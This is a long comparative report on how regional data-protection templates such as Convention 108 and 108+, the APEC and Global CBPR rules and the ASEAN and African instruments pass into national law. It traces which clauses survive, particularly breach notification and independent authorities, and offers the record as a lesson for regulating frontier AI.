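# Which Safety Provisions Survive When Regional Model Frameworks Become National Law: The Data-Protection Record and Frontier AI

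## How a regional template becomes national law

A regional template is a text that national legislators draw on for their own laws, written by a group of states or an international body. It may be a treaty, a statement of principles without legal force, or a draft statute that a parliament could pass almost unchanged. Legislators usually keep some clauses, soften or omit others, and add a few of their own, so two countries that start with the same text can end up with quite different laws.

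Data protection, the law on how organisations handle information about people, has a long record of regional templates becoming national law. Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973, and by March 2025, 172 countries had one (Greenleaf, *172 countries with data privacy laws*, 2025). An average of 3.3 countries a year adopted their first law over those 52 years, and the average since 2020 has been 5.4. Many countries have also gone through the process more than once, by revising their laws. Greenleaf's *Global data privacy laws 2025* (2025), the ninth in a series of biennial surveys, is the first to conclude that revisions of existing laws now matter more than first laws in new countries.

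Legislators are beginning to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many of the governments deciding what to copy are middle powers, which are states other than the United States and China with real economic or diplomatic weight. AI law is too new to show which clauses last, but data protection law has more than forty years of results from many countries and several competing templates. The comparison is imperfect because almost every organisation holds personal data, while only a handful of companies train frontier models.

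### The kinds of template

Treaties have the most direct route into national law. A state that joins one takes on a duty under international law, but signing alone does not create that duty. According to UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, a state must ratify the treaty or accede to it (join after others have concluded it), and may then need domestic legislation before the terms apply at home. The main example in data protection is the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing* (1981), known as Convention 108. Article 4 requires each party to put the treaty's basic principles into domestic law by the day the treaty takes effect for that party. Article 25 prohibits reservations, the formal opt-outs that many treaties allow.

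Other parts of the treaty are more flexible. A state may declare that it will not apply the treaty to certain categories of files. It may also derogate, within limits, from several of the principles for reasons such as state security and public safety. Article 11 allows it to give people more protection than the treaty requires.

A non-binding framework creates no duty to legislate, so it becomes national law only if the people drafting a bill choose to borrow from it. ASEAN's *Framework on Personal Data Protection* (2016), adopted by ministers from ten Southeast Asian states, expressly disclaims any obligation under domestic or international law. The states "will endeavour" to implement its principles, and a state that is not ready can defer the whole framework by notifying the others in writing. The privacy framework of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, APEC (2015), can be implemented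 without a statute, since member economies may use legislation, administrative measures, industry self-regulation or a mixture of these.

Model laws are written as statutes for parliaments to adapt. UNCITRAL describes a model law as a "suggested pattern" and notes that it has no signatories. *Presentation on Zimbabwe Data Protection Bill* (Chetty, 2013), given to Zimbabwean officials on behalf of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, explains how Zimbabwe adapted the model data-protection law of the Southern African Development Community (SADC). A national assessment gathered the existing Zimbabwean laws relevant to privacy. The drafters then compared those laws with the model in a "cross-walk table" and used the table to settle the bill's content, so both existing law and the model shaped the bill.

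No state had to use the SADC text, but it has informed most data-protection laws in the region, according to the Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA). MISA counts non-binding status among the text's shortcomings.

Certification schemes apply to companies, not states. The best known is the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR), which began in APEC and now has a global version with nine members. IMDA's *Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (Global CBPR) Certification* sets out the process for firms in Singapore, which volunteer, complete a self-assessment, and undergo a check by an outside body. The EDPS (2024), the data-protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, notes that the members agreed the scheme's rules but that enforcement depends on each member's domestic law.

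The scheme enters that domestic law through the rules on sending personal data abroad. Many statutes restrict these transfers unless the recipient will protect the data to a comparable standard, and a regulator can accept the scheme's certificate as meeting that test. Regulators in Singapore and Japan have both done this without a new Act. Singapore's regulator, PDPC (2020), listed CBPR certification as a new option alongside contracts and binding corporate rules. Japan's regulator added the global version on 12 December 2025 by amending its guidelines, as Baker McKenzie (2026) reports.

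Standard contracts work in much the same way. ASEAN (2021) offers Model Contractual Clauses that companies may put into their agreements when they send data across borders. The obligations in these clauses derive from the 2016 framework. The clauses bind only the companies that sign them, and a member state's law prevails where the two conflict. They gain wider legal importance when a national regime such as Singapore's accepts a contract as proof of comparable protection.

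### Two meanings of transposition

EU member states have a legal duty to transpose directives into national law. A directive sets a binding result and a deadline, and each state writes its own law to achieve that result. The European Commission can take a government that fails to do so to court. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive worked this way. It left mismatches between national laws that became increasingly burdensome, according to *Africa in the Information Age* (Bryant, 2021). The EU replaced the directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so most of the GDPR's provisions don't need to be transposed.

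Outside the EU, "transposition" more loosely means writing a template's content into national law, whether or not the state has a duty to do so. Officials use the word this way too. The programme for the July 2013 meeting in Harare, on ITU's *Republic of Zimbabwe* page, is titled "National Transposition of SADC Model Laws", though Zimbabwe had no obligation to transpose them.

Under the looser sense, nobody can say how much of a model a country must copy before it counts as having transposed it. MISA runs into this problem with the SADC model law. Does a country qualify if it borrows only the provision on data transfers, or must it offer substantially all of the model's protection? The question has no good answer for a whole law, though it is manageable for a single clause.

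### What can happen to a clause

A regional template might contain a breach notification rule, which requires reporting when personal data has been leaked or stolen. A hypothetical example is "Report a serious breach to an independent authority within 72 hours." A national legislator can handle this clause in four ways, one of which, weakening it, takes three forms.

| Fate | What the national law might provide | What has changed |
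|---|---|---|
| Kept | Every organisation shall notify the independent Data Commission of a serious breach within 72 hours. | Only the wording |
| Weakened in scope | Companies shall report within 72 hours; ministries and the police need not. | Fewer bodies have the duty |
| Weakened in force | Organisations should endeavour to report as soon as practicable. | An aspiration replaces a duty, and the deadline has gone |
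| Weakened in enforcement | Organisations shall report within 72 hours, but the law sets no penalty for silence. | The duty stands with nothing behind it |
| Dropped | Nothing on breaches. | No duty |
| Kept, with an addition | Organisations shall report within 72 hours and shall also tell the people affected. | A further duty that the template lacked |

A law can weaken a clause in more than one of these ways at once. Sending the report to a minister's own department instead of an independent authority would also count as weaker enforcement, because the department may have reasons not to act on it.

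A law has kept a clause if it imposes the same duty with the same force, even if the wording differs. Copied wording is still useful as evidence of where a clause came from. Bryant compares the definition of "processing" in Ghana's Data Protection Act of 2012 with the EU directive's and finds them essentially identical. The overlap is too close for coincidence, but the Ghanaian list omits "recording" and "storage", which the European one includes. The definition's broad opening words may cover both anyway, though a company that only stores other people's data might argue that they don't.

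Weakening is harder to spot than dropping, because it often happens somewhere else in the statute. The SADC model law defined a data controller, the person or body that answers for a use of data, so as to include public bodies. The draft that Chetty presented in 2013 defined it as any natural or legal person "excluding a public body". Public bodies came back in only where some other legal instrument fixed the purpose of the processing and named them as controller. The draft's duties to inform people, keep data secure and notify the authority fall on the controller, so those few words in the definitions narrowed all of them while leaving the duties themselves untouched. (This was a draft bill, not the Act that Zimbabwe later passed.)

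A rule can also differ between parts of the same template. According to the introduction to ASEAN's model contract, a company that receives data must notify "the relevant authorities" and the sender of a breach. The operative clause for firms that process data on another's behalf mentions only the sender. A legislator or company working from the introduction would end up with a stronger rule than one working from the clause.

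### Five families of clause

Safety provisions do different jobs, and there is no reason to expect them all to fare alike. They fall into five families:

- Rules of conduct and individual rights. These govern what an organisation may do with data and what people can demand of it: collecting for a stated purpose, keeping records accurate, letting people see and correct their own file.
- Duties to assess and report. Breach notification belongs here, along with the impact assessment, a written study of the risks of a data use made before it begins. The nearest equivalents for frontier AI are the safety framework, a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks, and third-party evaluation, where an outside body tests or audits the model or the developer.
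- Authority and sanctions. Who oversees the law, with what powers and what independence, and what a violation costs. The usual overseer is a supervisory authority, a public body with the job of enforcing the law.
- Scope and exemptions. Who and what the law covers, including definitions like the Zimbabwean one. AI laws can draw this line with a compute threshold: a rule applies only to models whose training took more than a set amount of computation.
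- Cross-border rules. When data may leave the country, and when the law reaches a foreign company. An adequacy decision, the EU's finding that another country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely, is the best-known device.

A clause in one family can depend on clauses in other families to be effective. The 72-hour rule, for example, is a reporting duty, but it needs an authority to receive the report and a scope provision that does not exempt the most likely offenders.

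### Law as written, in force and enforced

A parliament can pass a clause years before anyone has to obey it. South Africa adopted its Protection of Personal Information Act in 2013 with no timetable for implementation. Some provisions took effect over the following years, but the law was not fully in force until 1 July 2020, and organisations then had another year to comply. Angola passed its data-protection law in 2011, but its data-protection agency did not start operating until 2019. India's parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, and the government has since issued rules to bring it into force, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*.

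So there are three separate questions about a clause: what the statute provides, whether that provision has taken effect, and whether anyone enforces it. Article 4 of Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised version of its 1981 treaty, covers all three. It requires each party to take the necessary measures in its law, to have them in force by the time it ratifies or accedes, and to "secure their effective application". The 1981 version has no equivalent phrase.

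The number of countries with a data privacy law depends on how the counter defines having one. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* counts 28 fewer countries than Greenleaf does. Different tests of what counts as a data privacy law could explain much of the gap, and laws passed but not yet in effect may explain some of the rest. In March 2021, Bryant listed twenty African countries with a comprehensive law that a regulator was actively enforcing, and seventeen where the law was not yet or only partly enforced or where existing laws gave some protection. The list of twenty is probably generous, because it includes Angola, where Bryant's own case study describes enforcement as "at a very early stage".

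When European officials judge adequacy, they look at both the content of the rules and the means of putting them into practice. *The European General Data Protection Regulation*, a 2018 article, describes some of the world's data-protection laws as "totally symbolic". Tunisia's law was close to that for a decade. The 2004 Act gave people rights to see and correct their data and to object to its use, and it set up an authority. But organisations began declaring their data processing regularly only in 2015, and during that decade the authority neither acted independently nor punished violations.

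Bryant attributes such failures to the "transplant effect". According to this theory from comparative law, when a law comes from abroad and the population does not know it, few people try to use it, and courts and lawyers get little practice in making it work. That may well describe Ghana, where interviews found little awareness of data protection. It fits Tunisia less well, because until 2011 the country had an authoritarian government, which had its own reasons not to want an independent authority looking into files, regardless of how well the public knew the law.

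## What Convention 108, the APEC rules and the ASEAN framework ask of states

A national law may lack a breach notification rule because its drafters removed the rule from the template they used or because that template never had one. Telling these cases apart requires reading the templates and noting their dates, because the most influential one has changed a great deal since 1981.

### Convention 108 in 1981

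States that join Convention 108 must write a fairly short list of rules into domestic law. Under the Council of Europe's original text, organisations must obtain data fairly and lawfully, use it only in ways compatible with the purpose they stored it for, keep it accurate and secure, and stop holding it in identifiable form once they no longer need it. Sensitive data, such as health records and political opinions, needs extra safeguards. People can find out whether a file on them exists, obtain its contents, and have data corrected or erased if an organisation has processed it illegally. Article 10 requires "appropriate sanctions and remedies" and leaves each state to decide what is appropriate.

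The treaty does not require breach notification, impact assessments or an independent supervisory authority. Article 13 makes each party designate an authority, but only for mutual assistance, which means answering requests for information from its counterparts abroad and handling requests from people living in other countries. An office inside a ministry could do that job, so a country could have adopted every principle in the treaty in 1990 without creating a regulator.

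Council of Europe members can sign and ratify Convention 108 at any time. Other states need an invitation from the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body. Any committee member whose country is already a party can block the invitation, because those members must agree unanimously. The 1981 text sets no procedure for examining a candidate's law before inviting it.

The treaty took effect in October 1985, but no state from outside the Council of Europe acceded until Uruguay did in April 2013. Mauritius, Senegal, Tunisia, Cabo Verde, Mexico, Argentina and Morocco followed between 2016 and 2019. The Council's *Methodology for the First Round of Evaluation under Convention 108+* lists 55 parties, which are the Council's 46 members, these eight states, and Russia.

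The right to exclude categories of files softens the ban on reservations, but a state that excludes a category cannot insist that other parties protect it. A state also cannot exclude files that its own data-protection law already covers. If it later extends that law to excluded files, it has to remove them from its list of exclusions.

Hardly anyone checks whether states comply with Convention 108. Its consultative committee may propose improvements and, if a party asks, give an opinion on how the treaty applies. The committee cannot inspect a party's law on its own initiative, and the treaty sets no penalty for a party that ignores its duties. Expulsion from the Council of Europe does not remove a state from the treaty, so Russia, expelled in 2022, is still listed as a party. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Work Programme for the Period 2025-2029* (2025), the committee responded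 by changing its rules of procedure to restrict expelled states' participation in its work.

### The 2001 protocol and Convention 108+

An additional protocol of 2001 filled two of the gaps. It required parties to set up supervisory authorities that act with complete independence and can investigate and intervene. It also restricted data transfers to countries outside the treaty unless the recipient ensures adequate protection. But the protocol, in force from 2004, was a separate treaty, so a state could belong to Convention 108 without joining it. A law based on the 1981 text alone therefore follows a template without these two requirements.

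The Council of Europe's modernised treaty, *Convention 108 Plus* (2018), puts these requirements into the main text and adds two duties that the older texts lacked, one on reporting and one on assessment. A controller must notify the supervisory authority "without delay" of any breach that may seriously interfere with people's rights. The treaty sets no deadline in hours and does not require the controller to tell the people affected. A national law that sets a 72-hour limit, or makes a company write to its customers, goes beyond the treaty.

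Under Convention 108+, organisations must examine the likely effect of their data processing on people's rights before they start, and design the processing to minimise the risk. They do not have to put the examination in writing or send it to anyone, although a separate duty to be able to demonstrate compliance encourages them to keep a record. A statute that requires a written impact assessment therefore goes further than the treaty.

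The text is much more demanding about supervisory authorities. They must have powers to investigate, to issue decisions on violations and to go to court, or at least to bring violations to a court's attention. They may neither seek nor accept instructions. The state must give them adequate resources and consult them on bills that involve personal data. An authority "may, in particular, impose" administrative sanctions, but the treaty sets no amounts, so legislators have no figure to copy or reduce.

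Article 29 prohibits reservations again, and this time states also lose the option of excluding categories of files by declaration. They do keep some exceptions, and these vary from clause to clause:

- Breach notification, transparency and individual rights can all give way to national security, public safety, the state's important economic interests and several other aims. The exception has to be in law, and it has to be necessary and proportionate.
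- The duty to examine impact in advance has no exception of this kind. A state may adjust it to the type of data, the nature of the processing and the size of the organisation.
- For national security and defence, a state may also disapply the international evaluation of its law and most of the authority's powers. Some independent body must still review that processing.

So a breach rule that exempts the intelligence services may be fully consistent with Convention 108+, even though it would count as weakened when compared with a template that has no such exception.

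### Who would check, and when

Before a candidate can accede to 108+, a new body, the Convention Committee, must examine its level of protection, write an opinion and, where necessary, recommend changes. An expert paper for the Council of Europe describes the purpose as "objective verification" before the Committee of Ministers issues an invitation. The Council of Europe's explanatory report describes the treaty as open to "any State around the globe complying with its provisions", but every existing party must also agree to the accession. This gives non-European parties a veto that they did not have under the 1981 text.

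States that already belong to Convention 108 can ratify the new version without a prior examination. They promise that the necessary laws are in force when they ratify, and the committee reviews this afterwards. The Council's secretariat has proposed a first round of reviews covering all the ratifying parties once the treaty takes effect. It would draw on a questionnaire, statutes, court decisions, regulators' reports and information about regulators' resources. This would be a considerable improvement on the 1981 arrangements, because such a review should reveal when an authority has a good statute but no staff.

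A party that fails the review receives recommendations. Adopting them takes a four-fifths majority, and the party under review does not vote. If the EU itself joins, the four-fifths must also include a majority of the non-EU parties, which would stop EU members from adopting recommendations alone. The treaty provides no fine, suspension or court for a state that does not act on the recommendations.

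None of this machinery is running yet. The amending protocol that creates 108+ opened for signature in October 2018. It was to take effect once every party to Convention 108 had ratified it or, after five years, once 38 had done so, in which case it would apply only among those that had ratified. (Anyone reading the consolidated text will find a requirement of just five ratifications in Article 26. That is the old treaty's rule, carried over.)

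Moldova became the 34th state to ratify Convention 108+ on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The Council of Europe's *50th plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (2026) gives the same total for June, and its *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists no further ratifications in September, October or early November. To reach the required 38, four more states would have had to ratify in July and August, and only three had ratified in the previous two and a half years. Convention 108+ was therefore almost certainly still not in force in late 2026.

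The four missing ratifications could easily come from within the EU. According to the lists of parties and ratifications, eight EU members have not ratified: Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. All eight already apply the GDPR, so they are probably not holding back out of reluctance to impose duties like these on companies. National security may be part of the reason, because 108+ covers it and the GDPR does not. In March 2026 the European Commission told the treaty committee's bureau that it would support member states' efforts, according to the Council of Europe's *65th meeting of the Bureau of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (2026).

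Of the eight non-European parties, only Mauritius, Uruguay and Argentina have ratified 108+. Mexico, Morocco, Senegal, Tunisia and Cabo Verde are still bound by the 1981 text, and by the 2001 protocol if they have joined it. Their legislators can copy from 108+, but they have no treaty duty to adopt its breach notification clause.

### APEC and the certification of firms

APEC has 21 members, which it calls economies because Hong Kong and Taiwan take part alongside states. Its 2004 Privacy Framework sets out nine principles. The first is preventing harm, and the others include notice, security, access and accountability. The 2015 revision added that economies should consider setting up privacy enforcement authorities and encouraging or requiring organisations to report significant breaches. Because the revision recommends only that economies consider these measures, an economy can follow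 it without adopting either.

Since the framework requires no legislation, APEC needed some other way of getting companies to follow it. The Cross-Border Privacy Rules, which APEC leaders endorsed in 2011, supply one through certification:

1. An economy applies to join. It needs a public authority that can enforce the scheme's requirements against companies under domestic law, and that authority must take part in an arrangement for cooperating with its counterparts abroad.
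2. The scheme recognises an "accountability agent", a body that may certify companies in that economy.
3. A company fills in a questionnaire about its data practices. The agent compares the answers and the company's policies with the scheme's programme requirements, asks for changes where they fall short, and issues a certificate that the company has to renew.
4. If the company later breaks the rules, the agent can suspend the certificate, and the public authority can take action under whatever law it enforces.

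The United States, which has no comprehensive federal privacy statute, is the clearest example of certification taking the place of legislation. A private body, BBB National Programs, certifies companies under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The Global CBPR Forum's *BBB National Programs* names the FTC as the enforcement authority. A certified company has publicly promised to follow the scheme's rules, and the FTC can treat a broken promise as a deceptive business practice. The FTC can therefore enforce the privacy principles against that company even though Congress has not passed any of them. In Japan and Singapore, which have general data-protection statutes, certification adds to duties that every company already has.

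The scheme does not protect people whose data is held by an uncertified company, and it does not cover government bodies. States have to do little more than keep an enforcement authority available. The Global CBPR Forum's *Privacy Certifications* describes the system as one that "bridges differing national privacy laws", which is a fair description of its purpose, since it was never meant to raise those laws to a common level.

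Nine economies took part under APEC: Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. In 2022 participants set up a separate body, the Global CBPR Forum, so that governments outside APEC could join. Mauritius, Bermuda and the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own data-protection law, became associates in 2024. The Forum also announced new members on its *News* page in September 2025, so it may now have more than nine members.

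The number of certified companies remains small, far below the number of organisations a general statute would cover in even a small country. The global certificates launched on 2 June 2025 with about 100 certified companies, covering more than 2,000 entities including affiliates (Global CBPR Forum, 2025). The Global CBPR Forum's *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report* (2026) still lists increasing the number of certified organisations as one of five strategic goals, fifteen years after APEC endorsed the scheme.

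However, the scheme can change its rules faster than a treaty can. In May 2025 the Forum announced plans to add requirements on breach notification, children's information and sensitive data. It released updated programme requirements the following March (Global CBPR Forum, *Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) Forum Spring Workshop 2026*, 2026). Convention 108+, which has its own breach rule, was adopted in 2018 and was still awaiting ratifications.

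### ASEAN's framework and contracts

The seven principles of ASEAN's 2016 framework cover consent and purpose, accuracy, security, access and correction, transfers abroad, retention, and accountability. Only ASEAN members take part, and none of them has to pass a law, because the framework disclaims any legal obligation. No outside body examines what they do, and a state that does nothing faces no sanction.

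The scope provisions are just as permissive. A state may exempt any area, person or sector from the principles, and the framework does not cover government activities that the state considers suitable for exemption. It also does not call for a supervisory authority, penalties, impact assessments or breach notification. A Southeast Asian statute can therefore exempt the police and most ministries and still follow the framework, while an independent regulator in the same statute would be the drafters' own addition.

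ASEAN's Model Contractual Clauses of 2021, which it calls a "voluntary standard", come in two sets. One covers transfers from a company to a contractor that processes the data for it, and the other covers transfers between two companies that each decide how to use the data. A company that breaks the clauses faces a claim for breach of contract, but the people who suffer the loss may not be parties to that contract.

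A binding agreement may eventually place firmer duties on ASEAN members. In 2023, ASEAN began negotiating its Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which covers cross-border data flows and data protection, among other subjects. Ministers announced in October 2025 that they had substantially concluded the talks, and they planned to sign in 2026. Members must also ratify the agreement before it binds them. How much it adds on safety will depend on whether its data-protection articles require particular clauses or, like many trade agreements, only some kind of legal framework in each member state.

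### The African instruments

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) adopted its Supplementary Act on personal data protection in 2010. The Act is a strong form of template because it is part of the community's treaty law and binds every member without separate accession. Each member must pass a data-protection law and establish an independent authority that can impose sanctions. Transfers outside the community require adequate protection in the receiving country. A state can escape these duties only by leaving ECOWAS. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left in January 2025.

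The African Union's Malabo Convention has similar content and a much wider potential membership, but it binds only the states that ratify it. The Union adopted it in June 2014, and it came into force on 8 June 2023, after the required 15 states had ratified it. Like the ECOWAS act, it relies on an older method of control, in which organisations declare their data processing to the authority before they start and obtain permission for the riskier kinds. Neither text includes a general duty to notify data breaches, so a West African law without such a duty may match both regional templates exactly.

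The SADC model law is not binding, but it is more specific on this point. It provides for an independent authority and requires controllers to notify it of security breaches. Its transfer rules make it easier to send data to recipients in member states that have transposed the model than to recipients elsewhere. This is one of the few incentives in these texts for neighbouring states to legislate, and it works only if the country sending the data has kept the transfer clause.

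### The templates compared

Binding instruments do not always have stronger provisions than non-binding ones. The 1981 treaty binds 55 states but has no breach-notification clause, while the SADC model binds none and has one. The date of a national law also affects whether an omission counts as a dropped clause. A 2005 law based on Convention 108 could omit breach notification without dropping anything from its template, whereas a 2020 law based on 108+ could not.

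Some countries also have several templates to choose from. Mauritius has ratified 108+ and the Malabo Convention, belongs to SADC, and is an associate of the Global CBPR Forum. A breach clause in its law could have come from more than one of these, or directly from the GDPR. A clause's survival rate is the share of laws that contain it, among those drafted using a template that contains it. Calculating this rate therefore requires knowing which text the drafters used.

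| Template | Conduct and rights | Assessing and reporting | Authority and sanctions | Scope and exemptions | Cross-border rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 108 (1981) | Core principles, access, correction | None | Sanctions required; no independent authority | Public and private sectors; states may exclude types of file | Free flow between parties, with exceptions |
| 2001 protocol | Adds none | None | Adds an independent authority | No change | Adds limits on transfers to non-parties |
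| Convention 108+ (2018, not in force) | Wider rights, including on automated decisions | Breach notification; prior examination of impact | Independent authority with powers and resources | Public and private sectors; limited exceptions | Free flow between parties, with exceptions; appropriate protection elsewhere |
| APEC framework (2015) | Nine principles | Breach notification suggested | Authority suggested | Public and private sectors; economies set exceptions | Sender remains accountable |
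| Global CBPR | Duties for certified companies | Breach notification in the 2025 plan for updated requirements | Certifying agent, backed by an existing authority | Certified companies only | Certificate supports transfers |
| ASEAN framework (2016) | Seven principles | None | None | States may exempt any sector | Consent or reasonable steps |
| ASEAN model clauses (2021) | Contractual duties | Breach notice under the contract | Contractual remedies | Companies that sign | Main purpose of the text |
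| ECOWAS act (2010) | Principles and rights | Prior declaration or permission; no breach duty | Independent authority with sanctions | Public and private sectors | Adequate protection outside ECOWAS |
| SADC model law | Principles and rights | Breach notification | Independent authority | Public and private sectors | Easier transfers to states that have transposed the model |
| Malabo Convention (2014) | Principles and rights | Prior declaration or permission; no breach duty | Independent authority with sanctions | Public and private sectors | Adequate protection outside the African Union |

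## Which clauses national laws contain

Older clauses are much more common in national laws than newer ones. All 35 African data-protection laws in force in 2022 gave people a right to correct their records, but *Data Protection* (Cottier and Greenleaf, 2022) names only 17 that made organisations report data breaches. Counts like these don't show whether the drafters' template contained a clause.

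### Three generations of standards

Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor, has done most of the counting. He sorts data-protection standards into generations by the texts that introduced them. *Convention 108 and Convention 108+* (Greenleaf 2018) describes the first generation as nine elements common to Convention 108 and the 1980 privacy guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The EU's 1995 directive added the ten principles that make up the second. The GDPR and Convention 108+ introduced the third, which Cottier and Greenleaf divide into clauses found in both texts and clauses found only in the GDPR.

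| Generation | Source | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| First (1980s) | OECD guidelines, Convention 108 | Limited collection, accuracy, security, access, correction |
| Second (1995) | EU directive | Deletion after use, right to object, independent authority, limits on automated decisions |
| Third, shared (2016–18) | GDPR and Convention 108+ | Breach notification, stronger consent, strong powers for authorities, demonstrable accountability |
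| Third, GDPR only (2016) | GDPR | Mandatory impact assessments, data protection officers, fines based on turnover |

Demonstrable accountability means an organisation must be able to prove it complies. A data protection officer is a person inside the organisation who oversees compliance.

Some clauses fit this scheme awkwardly. Convention 108 already required extra safeguards for sensitive data in 1981, yet Cottier and Greenleaf place them in the second generation. They also treat mandatory impact assessments as a GDPR invention, whereas Greenleaf's 2018 slides include some among the requirements of 108+. (The treaty requires an examination of risk but nothing in writing, so either answer is defensible.)

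Greenleaf's surveys also have a selection effect, because he counts a statute as a data privacy law only if it meets minimum standards drawn from the international agreements. A law without most of the first-generation clauses is left out, which by itself guarantees that those clauses look common.

### The second generation outside Europe

By November 2018, 128 countries had data privacy laws, 75 of them outside Europe. According to Greenleaf, those 75 laws contained on average at least seven of the ten second-generation principles. The twenty largest economies outside Europe with such laws averaged six in 2017. *Asian Data Privacy Laws* (Greenleaf 2018) reports an average of five in Asia.

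The Asian slides, from October 2018, give the seven-out-of-ten figure for all 128 laws, including Europe's. The difference matters because, if the 53 European laws had all ten principles and the average were exactly seven, the other 75 would average just under five. The November wording is more specific and is probably what Greenleaf meant, but the figure is rough either way. An average also can't show which three principles a typical law lacks, and the lack of an independent authority matters more than most other omissions.

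European influence on these laws was already strong before the GDPR. In 2012 Greenleaf examined 33 of the 39 data privacy laws that then existed outside Europe. *The European model*, published by the French data-protection regulator CNIL, cites him as finding that 32 of the 39 were very similar to the 1995 directive. Since he examined only 33, he probably found that nearly all the laws he looked at were similar to it.

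### Newer clauses in 2018

Greenleaf's November 2018 slides also count individual third-generation clauses in laws outside Europe. He had assessed about 30 of 69 laws, so the totals are minimums and are better read as shares of 30 than of 69. The last column below gives the number of different countries he names for each clause.

| Clause | Total given | Countries named |
|---|---|---|
| Authority can make binding decisions and impose sanctions, including fines | 20 | 18 |
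| Right to object to processing | 17 | 16 |
| Breach notification to the authority | 15 | 15 |
| Stronger consent requirements | 11 | 11 |
| Biometric or genetic data treated as sensitive | 11 | 11 |
| Data protection officers | 10 | 10 |
| Direct liability for contractors that process data | 9 | 9 |
| Mandatory impact assessments for high risks | 4 | 4 |
| Authorities must cooperate on international complaints | 4 | 4 |
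| Demonstrable accountability | 3 | 3 |

The two largest totals don't match their lists. The first list has Madagascar twice and is still one name short of 20. Both lists include Guinea-Bissau, which still had no data-protection law in 2022, according to Cottier and Greenleaf. The breach list wrongly omits Brazil. Greenleaf reported three months later in Privacy Laws & Business (2019) that Brazil's 2018 law requires organisations to notify both the authority and the people affected. With these corrections, the top three clauses appear in the laws of 17, 15 and 16 countries, which are too close to rank.

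The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much more reliable, because it is too large for any plausible number of errors in the lists to eliminate. About half the assessed laws required breach notification, while only four required impact assessments and three required organisations to demonstrate compliance.

The sample is regionally uneven, though. Of the 29 countries Greenleaf names, 16 are African and only two, Brazil and Mexico, are Latin American. This matters most for the right to object, since 15 of the 16 countries listed as having it are African. That right also dates from the 1995 directive, so its high count is weak evidence of how quickly countries adopted new ideas. Breach notification had spread more widely, with nine of the 15 countries listed outside Africa, including Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea.

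The table also cannot show which clauses legislators rejected, because some of the laws, such as Ghana's from 2012, are older than both the GDPR and 108+. Greenleaf points out on another slide that two of the clauses, those on data protection officers and cooperation between authorities, are not explicit in 108+.

Benin is a better test, because its 2017 digital code came after the GDPR and borrows heavily from it. Greenleaf calls it the most GDPR-like legislation outside the EU. It includes breach notification to the authority and to the people affected, impact assessments, data protection officers, data portability and a right to be forgotten. He found no equivalent of the GDPR's clauses on demonstrable accountability, data minimisation or certification. Demonstrable accountability is also the rarest clause in his 2018 table, although Benin's code partly makes up for its absence by usually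 putting the burden of proof on the organisation.

### An independent count, and what has changed since

*Quantifying Key Characteristics of 71 Data Protection Laws* (Nieuwesteeg, 2016) codes six features of each law, using a 2013–14 handbook by the law firm DLA Piper. The sample includes Europe but not the United States. He found a data-protection authority in 58 countries and a breach notification duty in 21. Only five had a maximum penalty above €1 million, and about half the laws made violations a crime.

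Despite the paper's title, six of the 71 countries had no data-protection law. Of the other 65, 21 required breach notification, or about a third. Greenleaf's figure four years later was about half, but the samples are too different to treat this as a trend. Nieuwesteeg chose features that vary between countries and left out those that nearly all laws share, so his study can't show how common the basic principles are. It does confirm that data-protection authorities were far more common than breach-notification duties. Greenleaf's 2018 slides likewise report a separate authority in 90% of the 128 countries.

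Newer figures mostly count laws rather than clauses. In early 2019 Greenleaf wrote that further analysis was needed to establish which new principles countries were adopting most often. By 2023 he saw significant GDPR influence in up to 67 countries outside Europe, but he told Swift (2023), in *The GDPR resonates globally, perhaps even more outside Europe than in it*, that the parts they copied varied "a great deal". His 2023 and 2025 surveys come with tables of key features, but his public summary of the 2025 edition gives no clause totals to compare with those of 2018.

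The individual changes all add or strengthen provisions. Uruguay strengthened its rules on breach notification, accountability and data protection officers in a 2018 revision that Greenleaf's table does not reflect. The table lists six African countries with a breach-notification duty, and the 2022 list has 17. Part of that rise comes from better coverage rather than new laws, since Lesotho's Act, for instance, dates from 2011 but appears only in the later list.

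A newer study covers fewer laws in more depth. Negri-Ribalta, Sanchez Chamorro and colleagues analysed 21 regulations from G20 and other countries and interviewed 70 legal experts for *Comparing and Conceptualizing Data Protection Requirements Worldwide for Privacy Regulatory Compliance* (2026). They class consent as a common requirement and the right to be forgotten as a divergent one. This fits the older counts, since consent has a much longer history in these laws.

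### Thirty-five African laws

The most detailed comparison covers Africa. Cottier and Greenleaf checked the 35 laws then in force for 38 features covering all three generations. They report a right of correction in all 35 laws, a right of access in 34, a security duty in 33 and limits on collection in 32.

These figures, though high, may be slightly too low. The access list has only 33 names and omits Mauritius and Seychelles. Mauritius is a party to Convention 108, which requires a right of access, so the list is more likely to be wrong than the law. The security list also omits Mauritius, although the treaty requires security too. Kenya is missing from the lists for security and limited collection, which is odd because Cottier and Greenleaf cite its law as an example of the newer European standards reaching Africa. I would not read anything into the differences among counts of 32 to 35.

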